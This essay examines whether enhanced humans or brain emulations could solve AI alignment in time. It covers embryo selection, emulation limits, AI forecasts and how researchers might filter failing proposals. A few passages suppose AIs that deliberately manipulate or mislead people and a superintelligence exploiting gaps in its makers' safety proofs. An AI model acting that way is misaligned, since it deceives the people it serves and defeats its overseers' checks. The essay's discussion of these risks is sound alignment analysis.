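In 2011, Wei Dai proposed making humans smarter, but he later became more doubtful about human values themselves. He explained why in two December 2018 posts, listed on LessWrong under *Human-AI Safety*. AI systems usually behave well on inputs like their training data but may fail badly on others. For example, a self-driving car trained on dry roads may handle snow poorly. An attacker can also search for inputs that fool a system, such as a photograph of a bus altered too slightly for people to notice but enough for a program to classify it as an ostrich.

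Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be any more robust. He had once thought of human moral failures as something like software bugs that show up in rare cases. The comparison with AI made him suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations and badly outside it.

He gave the example of a computer game in which creatures evolve that appear sentient. Most people have no reliable instinct about whether the player may turn the game off, whether it helps to save it first if she never plans to resume it, or whether it matters if the same creatures are already living in other copies of the game. Leaving the game running just to be safe could also be a mistake, because running something else on the computer might do more good.

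Even an AI that is sincerely trying to help could put people in unfamiliar situations. It could give them power faster than their morals could adapt, or offer them entertainment they couldn't resist. If they asked for moral advice, it might produce an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Other AIs might mislead people on purpose, and Dai expects them to have the advantage over AIs that try to protect people. An AI learning to manipulate someone can easily check whether it has worked by seeing whether the target changes his mind. An AI learning to protect him has to tell manipulation apart from useful discussion, which is much harder. The target could refuse all outside contact, but then he would also stop learning from other people.

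One reader objected that gut feelings are the real safeguard, because they tell people not to kill a whole class even when a grand theory promises a golden age afterward. Dai replied that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience. He came to think that instinct and reasoning should check each other, but noted that both can fail in the same direction, as they perhaps do in cults. Another reader thought the comparison with AI was too pessimistic, because deliberate reasoning has served people well in conditions very unlike those they evolved in.

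Even people without enhancement are exposed to these failures once AI changes their lives quickly enough, and a halt would at least slow those changes. Enhancement could make the failures more or less likely. A cleverer person spots more bad arguments, but she also invents more of them and finds better reasons to believe them. Her work would also immediately raise unfamiliar questions, such as what a superintelligence should do with the galaxy.

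Dai suggested that it might be safer to transfer power from humans to AIs designed from scratch to be safe. A critic doubted that anyone could build such an AI without relying on humans to say what counts as good. Dai also offered a compromise, in which the AI would ultimately answer to idealized humans, such as a group of emulated people living in a familiar, supportive virtual world where nobody could manipulate them.

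### What an emulation copies

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match what a brain does, while an emulation has to do so by reproducing the brain's internal processes, down to some chosen level of detail. This distinction is why whole brain emulation appeals to people who worry about alignment. A program that merely imitated a kind person might stop acting kindly when nobody was watching, but a copy of everything that made her kind would include the kindness, even if nobody understood how it worked.

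Participants in an early forum discussion added that developers of emulations would find it harder to neglect safety. An AI company can do so and still have a working product, but an emulation that works at all has probably copied most of the person's motives, because the same brain produces both her motives and competence.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a sceptical memo, describes how technicians would copy a brain. They would preserve it chemically, slice it, and photograph it in enough detail to show each connection between neurons. Software would then trace about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion connections. The process destroys the brain, so the original person has to die. To run the copy, scientists would also need to know how each kind of neuron responds to signals and changes with experience.

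Scientists understand the responses fairly well, since these take only milliseconds. They know much less about the changes, which unfold over minutes, days or weeks and allow a person to learn. An emulation that got the changes wrong might talk like the original at first but become a different person within a month. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares the likely result to long-term drug use, which leaves a person recognizable but changes her moods and personality. The brain is sensitive to small chemical differences. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and a change to one building block of a single enzyme measurably affects how they think. According to the memo, an uploaded person could quite possibly be "effectively drunk or insane".

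Researchers could use machine learning to fill the gaps in their knowledge of the brain, training the missing parts of an emulation until the whole performed well. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* warns that this would defeat the purpose of copying a brain, because it is much easier to train something to be useful than to make it human in the way that matters. The result might pass for a person for thirty seconds, then become steadily more alien as its inhuman way of learning took over.

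### Editing, copying and speeding up

A perfect emulation of an alignment researcher would be no better at alignment than she was. It would have to become smarter, run faster or work with many copies of itself to do what she could not.

Making an emulation smarter means editing it. An emulation could edit itself far more easily than a person could operate on her own brain, and it might damage its values by accident. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that if small chemical changes already alter a personality, an edit large enough to raise intelligence substantially should alter it more. The effects might also be harder to interpret than those of changes to an AI whose design people control. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* says that a successful emulation could probably improve itself well with safeguards, but still raises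 concerns about a person who is both very powerful and cut off from humanity.

Copying would also let emulations compete with one another. One forum commenter argued that if some edited themselves to spread faster, they would gradually replace those that kept their old values. Another commenter proposed uploading a thousand scientists and business people together, so that the decent ones could restrain any sociopaths. That would help if a few of the people were bad to begin with, but much less if the same faulty copying method had changed all thousand in the same way.

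Speed seems the safest of the three, because it doesn't have to change the person at all. In the same early discussion, one participant imagined a single authority, made up of emulations, that kept the world's AI development under control and spent billions of subjective years designing a safe AI. This would be an excellent approach if alignment only requires a very long period of work.

Today's hardware is far too slow to give emulations a billion years of thought in a year or so. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that an emulation could run at most about five times as fast as a living brain, given how quickly current chips can exchange signals. At that speed, a thirty-year halt would give it 150 years of thought, and a billion years of thought would take 200 million years. Running many emulations in parallel helps only a little, because each would need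 roughly 20,000 top-end AI chips, at about $40,000 an hour. All the AI chips the author expects to exist at the end of 2027 could run 5,000 emulations, which would do about as much thinking as 25,000 living people. The author calls these estimates rough and made many of them with an AI model's help, and future hardware may be much faster. But the estimates would have to be off by a factor of tens of thousands for even all the copies together to do a billion years of thinking in a year or so.

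Nobody knows how 150 years of such work would affect a mind, either. No human has lived that long, so even an unedited emulation would eventually go beyond human experience.

### Brain-like AI along the way

Emulation research might also produce dangerous AI before it produces an emulated person, because scientists will learn to copy some parts of the brain long before they can copy all of it. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* predicts that AI companies will take whichever parts make their systems more capable, without the parts that make people humane. It argues that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problems of emulation would be quite bad, although solving almost all of them would be wonderful. It mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist has spoken of discovering the brain's "core algorithm".

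A secret project might keep the partial results from AI companies, but the author doubts it could stay secret for as long as the work would take. The author is less worried about research that maps the brain's wiring without explaining how the brain learns.

So far, neuroscience appears to contribute little to AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* includes an estimate that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. This is somewhat reassuring about today's research, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about a project nearing success. A halt would also have to cover AI built from brain research, or the emulation project could become a way to get around the halt.

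### The state of the research

Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey, counts fewer than 500 people working on emulation worldwide. The field's past gives some reason for caution. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013 and received about €1 billion over a decade. Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder than expected, according to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025.

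The most advanced model of a whole animal in 2026 is a digital version of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. It wriggles roughly like a worm but cannot learn, and it isn't a copy of any individual worm. Scientists have known the worm's wiring for nearly forty years. They completed the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly in 2024 but don't yet have one for a mouse. A neuroscientist at MIT's McGovern Institute says a wiring diagram alone doesn't hold enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of every connection and recordings of the whole animal in action.

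The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identifies data as the main bottleneck, ahead of computers and algorithms. Nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. Faithful emulations of fruit flies, bees and small fish are increasingly plausible, perhaps within a decade and for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

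*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that advanced AI could cut this to about a year, but will also do almost any mental work far more cheaply than an emulation. Emulations would therefore matter mainly if the world had agreed to stop developing AI. In that case, however, researchers might have to work without the AI that was supposed to speed them up, so emulations would probably arrive later.

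### Four routes compared

The table lists the four routes from most to least likely to preserve human values. The ratings are judgments, since nobody has tried any of them.

| Route | Best reason to expect human values | Likeliest way to lose them | Prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest enhancement | Very clever people already exist and are mostly decent | Ambition, bad incentives, slow drift | Good |
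| Faithful emulation | It copies the whole person, including motives nobody understands | Errors in how the copy learns, or a very strange life | Good if the copy is accurate, which is hard to check |
| Extreme enhancement | A human brain and a human upbringing | The person is unlike anyone who has ever lived | Uncertain |
| Edited emulation | A human starting point | Edits change the values, and copies spread the change | Poor |

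Faithful emulation might rank first if someone could guarantee that the copy was accurate. But a mistake in how the emulation learns could take months to show, and the original would no longer be there to compare it with. Extreme enhancement ranks above edited emulation mainly because it is slow. A child with an IQ far beyond von Neumann's would still spend years among parents and teachers who could notice if something were wrong, while an edited emulation could change itself many times in an afternoon.

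Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal needs only modest enhancement, but enhancement might not stop at that level. If the enhanced researchers still found alignment too hard, the obvious next step would be to enhance themselves or their successors further. They would also be better than anyone else at doing this and at arguing that it was safe.

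## How much smarter could people be made, and how soon?

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen aims for many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above the mean, which is a more definite target than a step past Einstein. IQ tests set the mean at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean, at 15 points. About two thirds of people therefore score between 85 and 115, and seven standard deviations above the mean would be an IQ of 205. If ability follows a bell curve, about one person in a trillion reaches that level. Only about 100 billion people have ever lived, so probably nobody has reached it.

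Benson-Tilsen chose this level because he doubts that people alive today could solve the philosophical problems in alignment within a few decades. He doesn't aim higher because changing how humans develop carries risks. The target is far below the IQ of 300 that jdp found frightening, but high enough that we can only partly predict what such people would be like from experience with very clever people.

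A much less ambitious way to raise IQ is to remove lead from children's surroundings. A commenter on *New cause area* (2026), Benson-Tilsen's appeal to the effective altruism community, put one charity's cost of doing this at under a dollar per IQ point. Benson-Tilsen supports that work, but it does little to raise the top of the IQ range, and the gain can't be repeated once the lead is gone.

Cloning would make people of von Neumann's ability more common but would not produce anyone more able. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimates that clones of the most gifted donors would average three to four standard deviations above the mean. Nobody would need to know which genes were responsible for the donors' ability. But many countries ban human cloning, and nobody is known to have done it.

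### The best of ten embryos

Parents can already buy a weaker method. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) list four companies that offer polygenic embryo selection. A couple goes through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which usually produces several embryos. A laboratory takes a few cells from each, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. The couple then uses the embryo with the highest score first. Researchers estimate the effects of the variants by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people who have taken a cognitive test.

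A short formula gives the average gain over picking an embryo at random:

gain in IQ points = 15 × √½ × r × E(n)

Here r is how well the score predicts IQ differences between siblings, in standard deviations of IQ per standard deviation of score. The formula includes √½ because siblings have half as much genetic variance as the whole population. E(n) is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations.

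E(n) grows slowly. Gwern explains that after ten draws, the next one has about a one in ten chance of setting a new record. After 100 draws, the chance is about one in 100. Later records also tend to be smaller improvements on the previous one.

In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published a table of expected gains, which the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reproduces. They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. That would require a score that explains half the variation in IQ, and no such score exists. The last column below uses the best figure measured in siblings so far.

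| Embryos | E(n) | Shulman and Bostrom's gain (2014) | Gain with r = 0.448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 11.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points | 15.4 points |

Going from ten embryos to 1,000 only about doubles the gain. In their abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New Paper*, Shulman and Bostrom predict that the effects of this method alone over 50 years may be significant but probably won't be drastic.

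### What siblings reveal

The figure of 0.448 has to come from comparing siblings because a score can predict well for the wrong reason. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores picked up genes that were merely common in well-off families. Such a score can distinguish a banker's child from a labourer's, but it doesn't help a couple choose between two embryos that would grow up in the same house. Researchers therefore check whether the sibling with the higher score also does better on the test.

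A team that sells embryo scores published the strongest result of this kind in 2026. Among 4,642 pairs of British siblings, a score one standard deviation higher went with a result 0.355 standard deviations higher on a reasoning test. The test has only 13 questions, so luck affects the results considerably. After correcting for that and adding a smaller American sample, the team estimated 0.448. It kept its method secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't check the score itself. The score was also about a third less predictive among African Americans and about 40 per cent less predictive among East Asian Americans, because the team had built it from the DNA of people with European ancestry.

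Other researchers have been less encouraging. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) followed British twins from age seven to 26 and found that polygenic scores lost more of their predictive power within families than the commercial team reported. In *Why using genetic risk scores on embryos is wrong*, the geneticist Birney supports screening embryos for certain rare diseases but considers selection by polygenic score scientifically unsound. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) expected the top embryo to be only about 2.5 IQ points above the average, with a wide spread.

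The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev made a more generous estimate in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He calculated that selecting among ten embryos would add about six IQ points if the polygenic score captured everything that common genetic variants explain about IQ differences within families. For comparison, when one person takes an IQ test twice in 30 days, the two results differ by eight points on average.

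Gusev, the sceptic, disagrees with the sellers less than their tone suggests. The sellers' sibling result is 5.8 points before correcting for the short test, almost exactly Gusev's ceiling. The correction seems reasonable, since parents care about a child's ability, not her luck on 13 questions, but it adds only a point and a half.

Real clinics would achieve smaller gains than any of these figures. A typical IVF patient has about five embryos, which lowers the expected gain to 5.5 points even with the best score. The top embryo may also fail to survive freezing or to implant. When Gwern included such losses in a model based on two groups of real patients, the expected gain using 2016 scores fell from about three points to between 0.4 and 0.7. Parents may also want to select for health or height, and Medical Xpress (2019) points out that the embryo ranked highest for IQ may rank lowest for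 height.

### Selecting more than once

Iterated embryo selection avoids the slow growth of E(n) by selecting over several generations. Technicians would pick the best embryos from several couples, turn their cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, and combine these to make new embryos. Repeating this cycle would fit many generations into a few years. Each round reshuffles the genes, which creates new differences to select from. A single round would need nearly 600 embryos to double the gain from choosing the best of ten. Two rounds could achieve the same gain with about 30 embryos, ten from each of two couples and ten from crossing the best of each.

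The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. Gwern guesses that the whole process is more than ten years away, perhaps decades, and that the first embryos would cost $1 million to $100 million. Technicians would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children might be only distantly related to the parents who raised them.

Benson-Tilsen prefers methods that work on cells in a dish and make an embryo only at the end. One is iterated meiotic selection, in which technicians would repeatedly trigger meiosis, the cell division that shuffles chromosomes to make eggs and sperm, and keep the best cells each time. Benson-Tilsen's overview estimates that raising the polygenic score by ten standard deviations would take very roughly $100,000 and a few months, once somebody has learned to trigger meiosis in cells that can keep growing.

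Benson-Tilsen assumes that each standard deviation of score adds a third of a standard deviation of IQ, so raising the score by ten standard deviations would add 50 IQ points. At the 2026 rate of 0.448, the gain would be 67 points, and reaching his target of seven standard deviations of IQ would take a score about 16 standard deviations above the mean. No living person's score is likely to be more than six or seven above the mean. Geneticists have checked the relation between score and IQ only among ordinary people, so nobody knows whether it holds near 16.

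Gene editing could produce the same DNA by changing it directly. *How to Make Superbabies* describes engineered children who would live decades longer than their peers and be smart enough to do Nobel-level science. Unlike selection, editing requires knowing which variants cause higher IQ, and a polygenic score doesn't identify them. A variant may predict high IQ only because it sits near the variant that raises it. Children usually inherit the two together, so selecting for the first usually brings along the second, but editing only the first has no effect on IQ.

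Each edit also raises intelligence very little and may damage the DNA elsewhere. The remedy is to make a few edits at a time in stem cells, read their DNA after each round and throw away the damaged cells.

Repeated editing and iterated meiotic selection face the same unsolved problem. Chemical marks on the DNA control which genes are active, and an embryo needs the right pattern of marks from the start, so a cell with an excellent genome can still fail to become a healthy baby. Benson-Tilsen calls restoring that pattern the main bottleneck, but he still thinks this kind of engineering is the route that will work.

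One reason to doubt large gains is that evolution has had a long time to find them. Natural selection should already have made any easy change that raises intelligence without drawbacks, so the changes that remain probably have some. Benson-Tilsen replies that some of those drawbacks no longer matter. A brain that used more energy was dangerous in a famine, but the extra energy is trivial for someone with plenty of food. He also notes that technicians can select much more strongly than nature did.

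### Changing adults

An adult who became much smarter could start work at once, and an institution could choose her for her character, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. But the methods for adults are weaker. Gene editors would have to reach a large share of the cells in a living brain, where many of the relevant genes have already had their effect and the learning periods of childhood are over. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations. That would still be enough to bring an ordinary graduate student to the level of the best researchers in her field, if IQ were all that mattered.

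He expects little from connecting a brain to a computer, because nobody knows how to write a program that would help a person think through a philosophical problem. He thinks connecting distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people, is more promising, since neurons can learn to use signals from other neurons. But he thinks a major effect within one brain would take more than a million connections, and today's implants provide fewer than 10,000. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record.

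Methods for adults may not be quicker to develop, either. Geneticists can learn from millions of people who already carry different genes, but nobody has a comparable record of altered adult brains. A team that tried a new treatment on a volunteer might wait a year to learn whether it worked in that one person.

### Small shifts and rare people

A modest rise in average IQ can make exceptional people much more common. On a bell curve, about one person in 31,600 is more than four standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ above 160. If everyone's IQ rose by one standard deviation, or 15 points, those who would have scored above 145 would score above 160 on the current scale. About one person in 741 is in that group, so people above 160 would become about 43 times as common. A country with a million births a year would have about 1,350 such children in each year's cohort instead of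 32.

That calculation assumes every child gains 15 points. Gwern doubts that more than about 10 per cent of Americans would ever use IVF for selection. If one child in ten gained 15 points and the rest gained nothing, the country would have about 160 such children a year, five times as many as before.

Selecting the best of ten embryos raises average IQ by only 7.3 points. If the whole curve simply moved up by that amount, children more than four standard deviations above the old average would be seven times as common among those selected. But selection also makes the children slightly more alike, because embryos with unusually low scores are not chosen, so they would be only four to five times as common.

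These calculations use test scores, and a high score doesn't make someone a good alignment researcher. Benson-Tilsen calls IQ a very imperfect measure of problem-solving ability, though good enough for his purposes. Muehlhauser's 2013 doubt that rationality and philosophical skill rise reliably with IQ above about 140 applies to the people in this calculation. Many of them might also prefer other work. The IQ scale itself stops being meaningful at the level Benson-Tilsen has in mind, because test-makers define a score by comparing it with other people's results, and there is nobody to compare with someone at an IQ of 205.

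### The wait for the children to grow up

A critic of *New cause area* estimated that an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Children from embryos selected today would therefore start work between about 2047 and 2052. On average, their IQs would be only a few points higher than their siblings'.

The stronger methods would take longer. If development took ten years and approval another five, which is quick for a treatment that alters a whole human being, the first enhanced researchers would start work in the 2060s. Regulators might instead wait to see a small group of lightly altered children reach adulthood before allowing anything more drastic. That would add about 15 years, even if the laboratory work went just as fast. Better AI might shorten the laboratory work, but not the time children take to grow up.

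AI forecasts are on a different scale. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group expects that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

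Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as it has in the past. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Before this estimate, even the forecaster in the group who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50 per cent chance of such an AI researcher before 2029.

An embryo chosen today would be a newborn when Lifland and colleagues expect the AI researcher to arrive. If their forecast is 15 years too early, the child would be about 14. Genetic enhancement can't produce alignment researchers in time unless AI progress is much slower than in nearly all current forecasts or a halt to AI development lasts for decades.

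Benson-Tilsen accepts that a halt is the top priority, but argues in *New cause area* that people would still need a lasting way out of the danger, and the sooner the better. He doesn't think anyone should be more than 80 per cent sure that AI with fully general abilities will arrive within 15 years. Even someone who thinks it probably will, he argues, should value getting a way out in 40 years instead of 50, because the disaster might otherwise happen in those ten years. He estimates that this would lower the risk of extinction by about one percentage point.

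The size of the benefit depends on the yearly chance of a disaster. The table assumes that this chance stays constant until enhancement arrives, then falls to zero.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Chance of surviving 40 years | Chance of surviving 50 years | Gain from being ten years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 36% | 8 percentage points |
| 5% | 13% | 8% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 percentage point |
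| 50% | almost none | almost none | almost nothing |

Benson-Tilsen's figure of one percentage point matches the 10 per cent row. For someone who accepts the forecasts for 2027 and expects disaster soon afterward, the relevant rows are near the bottom, where speeding up enhancement achieves almost nothing. With a halt, a row nearer the top would apply, even if the halt had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year. Speeding up enhancement would then be worthwhile, but the gain has to be multiplied by the enhanced researchers' chance of success. If that chance is one in four, the gain falls from 8 percentage points to 2.

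## Could smarter researchers tell a working solution from a failing one?

Nobody can measure the enhanced researchers' chance of success in advance, but supporters of enhancement expect it to be higher than that of today's researchers for two reasons. Building an aligned superintelligence may take more intelligence than anyone now has. Smarter people may also be better at noticing when an idea will fail, which matters a great deal if nobody can correct the first failure.

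### Two thresholds

Wei Dai argued in 2011 that it would be a coincidence if building an aligned superintelligence took exactly as much ability as building an unaligned one. It can't take less, because an aligned superintelligence has to work as a superintelligence and also have the right goals. If building an aligned one took at least ten people with IQs of 200, he wrote, there would be little point in trying to do it directly.

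Benson-Tilsen argues that extra brainpower should help people trying to align a superintelligence much more than people who only want to make AI more powerful. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, people can make AI more powerful by trial and error, since failures are harmless until the AI becomes dangerous. People trying to align a superintelligence have to get it right beforehand, through theory and foresight.

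Luke Muehlhauser thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could solve alignment in 50 to 150 years without a race, but he expected a lack of rationality and philosophical skill to limit them before a lack of IQ did. He based this partly on knowing too many people with very high IQs who would welcome an AI that maximized Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given thing. Random noise scores highest on this measure, so these people had thought hard and still favored an AI that would fill the universe with noise.

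Dai's coincidence argument makes it likely that the thresholds differ, but we can't infer from it by how much. The thresholds also fall as other people work out the hard parts of a task. It took Newton and Leibniz to invent calculus, which teenagers now learn at school. Somebody still has to make the discovery first, and Dai and Muehlhauser disagree about whether an ordinary genius could do that given a century.

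Dai also pointed out that the risk of building a bad superintelligence while trying to build a good one is greatest somewhere between the two thresholds. People far below the first can't build a superintelligence even by accident, and people far above the second would seldom build a bad one. If today's researchers are still below the level where the risk peaks, a small enhancement could make them more dangerous, because they could then finish a design whose flaws they can't yet see.

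### Knowing when an idea will fail

One reader of Muehlhauser's post suggested a better question. How often would a team that *believes* it has built an aligned AI be right if its members had IQs of 150, and how often if they had IQs of 200?

Yudkowsky and Soares rest most of their case on the claim that smarter researchers could tell the difference. *Why would making humans smarter help?* compares an alchemist who feels sure that he is about to make gold with a physicist who knows how to make it by nuclear reactions. In principle, each should be able to tell which of these states of knowledge he is in, but the alchemists never could. Yudkowsky and Soares blame this on human carelessness and lack of self-awareness, which they think a smarter person could overcome. Scientists often cling to a favorite theory until the evidence has contradicted it several times, and some never give it up.

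Their hopeful example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from a few faint clues, long before anyone could measure the drift it predicts in satellite clocks. They think people a step or two smarter than him might catch themselves rationalizing, and might eventually succeed whenever they expect to. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident about new and difficult subjects.

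Both examples are less clear-cut than they look. One of the alchemists was Isaac Newton. *Nobelists Gone Wild* (Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues, 2021) recounts that he put much of his intellectual energy into alchemy and also searched the Bible for coded prophecies. So alchemy could fool one of the cleverest people who ever lived. Einstein published a version of his theory with the wrong equations in 1913 and defended it for about two years, partly by arguing that equations of the right kind were impossible. He found the error himself, but someone who made a similar error with a superintelligence would not have two years to find it.

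A forecaster is well *calibrated* if the things she calls 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. If one alignment proposal in 100 works, a researcher who gives every proposal a 1 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which one to build. Picking out the good one takes *discrimination*, the ability to give higher chances to the proposals that work. Calibration alone would prevent the disaster, because a researcher who knew she couldn't tell which proposals work would refuse to build any of them. But without discrimination she would never have a reason to stop refusing, so the halt would never end.

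### What a better filter is worth

By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted proposal works depends heavily on how often researchers reject bad ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of alignment proposals would work, and that researchers accept 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 proposals, they would accept nine of the ten that would work and 99 of the 990 that would fail. An accepted proposal would then have a nine in 108 chance of working, or about 8 per cent.

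Now let them accept only one failing proposal in 1,000. They still accept nine good proposals, but only about one bad one, so an accepted proposal is right about 90 per cent of the time. In general, if b is the share of proposals that work, s the share of working proposals that researchers accept, and f the share of failing proposals that they accept, then:

chance that an accepted proposal works = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

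Getting better at recognizing *working* proposals barely helps. If the first group of researchers accepted all ten working proposals instead of nine, 9 per cent of the proposals they accepted would work, instead of 8. Smarter researchers might also come up with better ideas, which would raise b. The table keeps s at 90 per cent and changes the other two.

| Share of proposals that work | Accept 10% of failures | Accept 1% of failures | Accept 0.1% of failures |
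|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Strict standards slow the search for a solution. The lenient researchers accept about one proposal in nine, while the strict ones go through about 100 to find one they would build. If each proposal took a year to develop, the strict group would take most of a century longer, and a team with a rival close behind would feel strong pressure to lower its standards. This is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares want the enhanced researchers to have decades and no competitors.

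Having several ordinary researchers check each proposal helps much less if they tend to miss the same flaws. If three reviewers each accept 10 per cent of failing proposals, and they make their mistakes independently, only 0.1 per cent of the failures get past all three. They would also turn down more good proposals, but 88 per cent of the proposals they all accepted would be right. People with similar training and similar brains, however, tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the failures that each reviewer accepts contain a flaw that nobody at their level can see. About 50 bad proposals in every 1,000 would then pass any number of reviews, and only about 13 per cent of the proposals that all three reviewers accepted would be right. Greater ability would help most if it let researchers see these shared flaws, because adding more reviewers at the same level can't.

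Medicine has a real filter of this sort. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, describe laboratory research on cancer as a diagnostic machine that picks out which ideas deserve a trial in patients. When a large project repeated some of the experiments, other laboratories couldn't reproduce many of the findings. Nobody knows how many real effects this research wrongly rejects. A cancer drug that fails in a trial costs money and sometimes leads to deaths, but the trial does reveal the failure.

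### Judging something more capable than the judge

Even a researcher with an IQ of 205 would be judging a machine far more capable than herself. A chess beginner can't tell whether a grandmaster's strange move is a blunder, and a good club player often can't either. Both can find out by watching the rest of the game, but on the first critical try with a superintelligence, researchers can't wait to see how its decisions turn out before judging them. So enhancement can't work by letting people check a superintelligence's decisions one at a time.

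A theory can sometimes get around this obstacle. The maximum efficiency of any heat engine depends only on the temperatures it works between. An engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin and gives it off at 300 can turn at most 1 − 300/500, or 40 per cent, of that heat into useful work. A patent clerk who knows this can reject a design that promises 60 per cent, even if the inventor is much cleverer and the clerk can't find the mistake in the drawings. The limit applies to every engine, including those nobody has thought of yet. A theory of alignment would similarly need to let people say what a system built in a certain way will never do, however capable it becomes.

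Alpöge and Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and most people who trust it could never have found it or even read it. If enhanced researchers could state "this AI is safe" as a theorem, their skill at judging ideas would hardly matter, because the checker would reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it.

The hard part is writing the theorem. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, but people still have to decide whether those match the world. For example, cryptographers can prove, under stated assumptions, that a code is secure against anyone who sees only the coded messages. Attackers have still recovered secret keys by measuring how much power a chip draws while it works, which the proof did not cover. A superintelligence would be far better than any human attacker at finding what its makers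 had left out.

A forum commenter who knows cryptography well expected that telling a working solution from a failing one would be many times harder in alignment than in most of computer science, where researchers can define their terms fairly easily, prove theorems about them and run programs to find bugs. In alignment, for example, nobody has a mathematical definition of what the owner of the flats meant when he asked for a lower heating bill.

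A theory or proof is at least easier for the researchers to judge. A definition stays the same while people argue about it, and it doesn't try to fool them. Hundreds of experts could spend years looking for flaws in it. But they would still need the judgment to recognize a flaw, so the Bayes calculation applies to definitions as well as to proposals.

Theories also let a few exceptional people pass on what they understand. Soares gives the example of Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few lines of mathematics that any trained physicist could use. Yudkowsky has said that a group that still needs his hints about alignment should wait and enhance itself further. Another forum commenter disagreed, noting that many physicists who could never have discovered quantum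 mechanics did valuable work once they had learned it. If alignment is like physics in this respect, only a few people need to be above Dai's second threshold, as long as everyone else can follow their work.

### Does intelligence protect people from bias?

The calibration argument depends on smarter people fooling themselves less. Psychologists have tested this within the ordinary range of ability, with mixed results.

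The least encouraging findings concern myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favor of one's own opinions or side. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, describe an experiment in which one group read that a German car was eight times likelier than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it. A second group read the same facts about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. Participants who scored above the group's average for intelligence showed as much bias as the rest. In another study, the researchers looked at 15 issues on which people's circumstances influenced their beliefs, such as smokers' views on secondhand smoke. The more intelligent half of the participants was no less biased on any of them.

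Most participants in this research were university students, so the less intelligent half was still fairly bright. Even so, Stanovich and his colleagues had expected at least some correlation between intelligence and bias, but several of the correlations were zero.

Intelligence does help when people are warned about a bias. In one kind of test, participants judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, even when the premises are false, such as the premise that all things people smoke are good for them. When researchers tell participants to ignore what they know about smoking, the more intelligent ones do better. Lilienfeld and colleagues offer a related explanation, which is that intelligence tests measure how well people think when they are trying as hard as they can, while tests of bias usually measure how people think when nobody has told them to be careful.

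A familiar puzzle shows the difference. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is five cents. Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* reports that many students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got the puzzle wrong, even though the arithmetic is easy for them.

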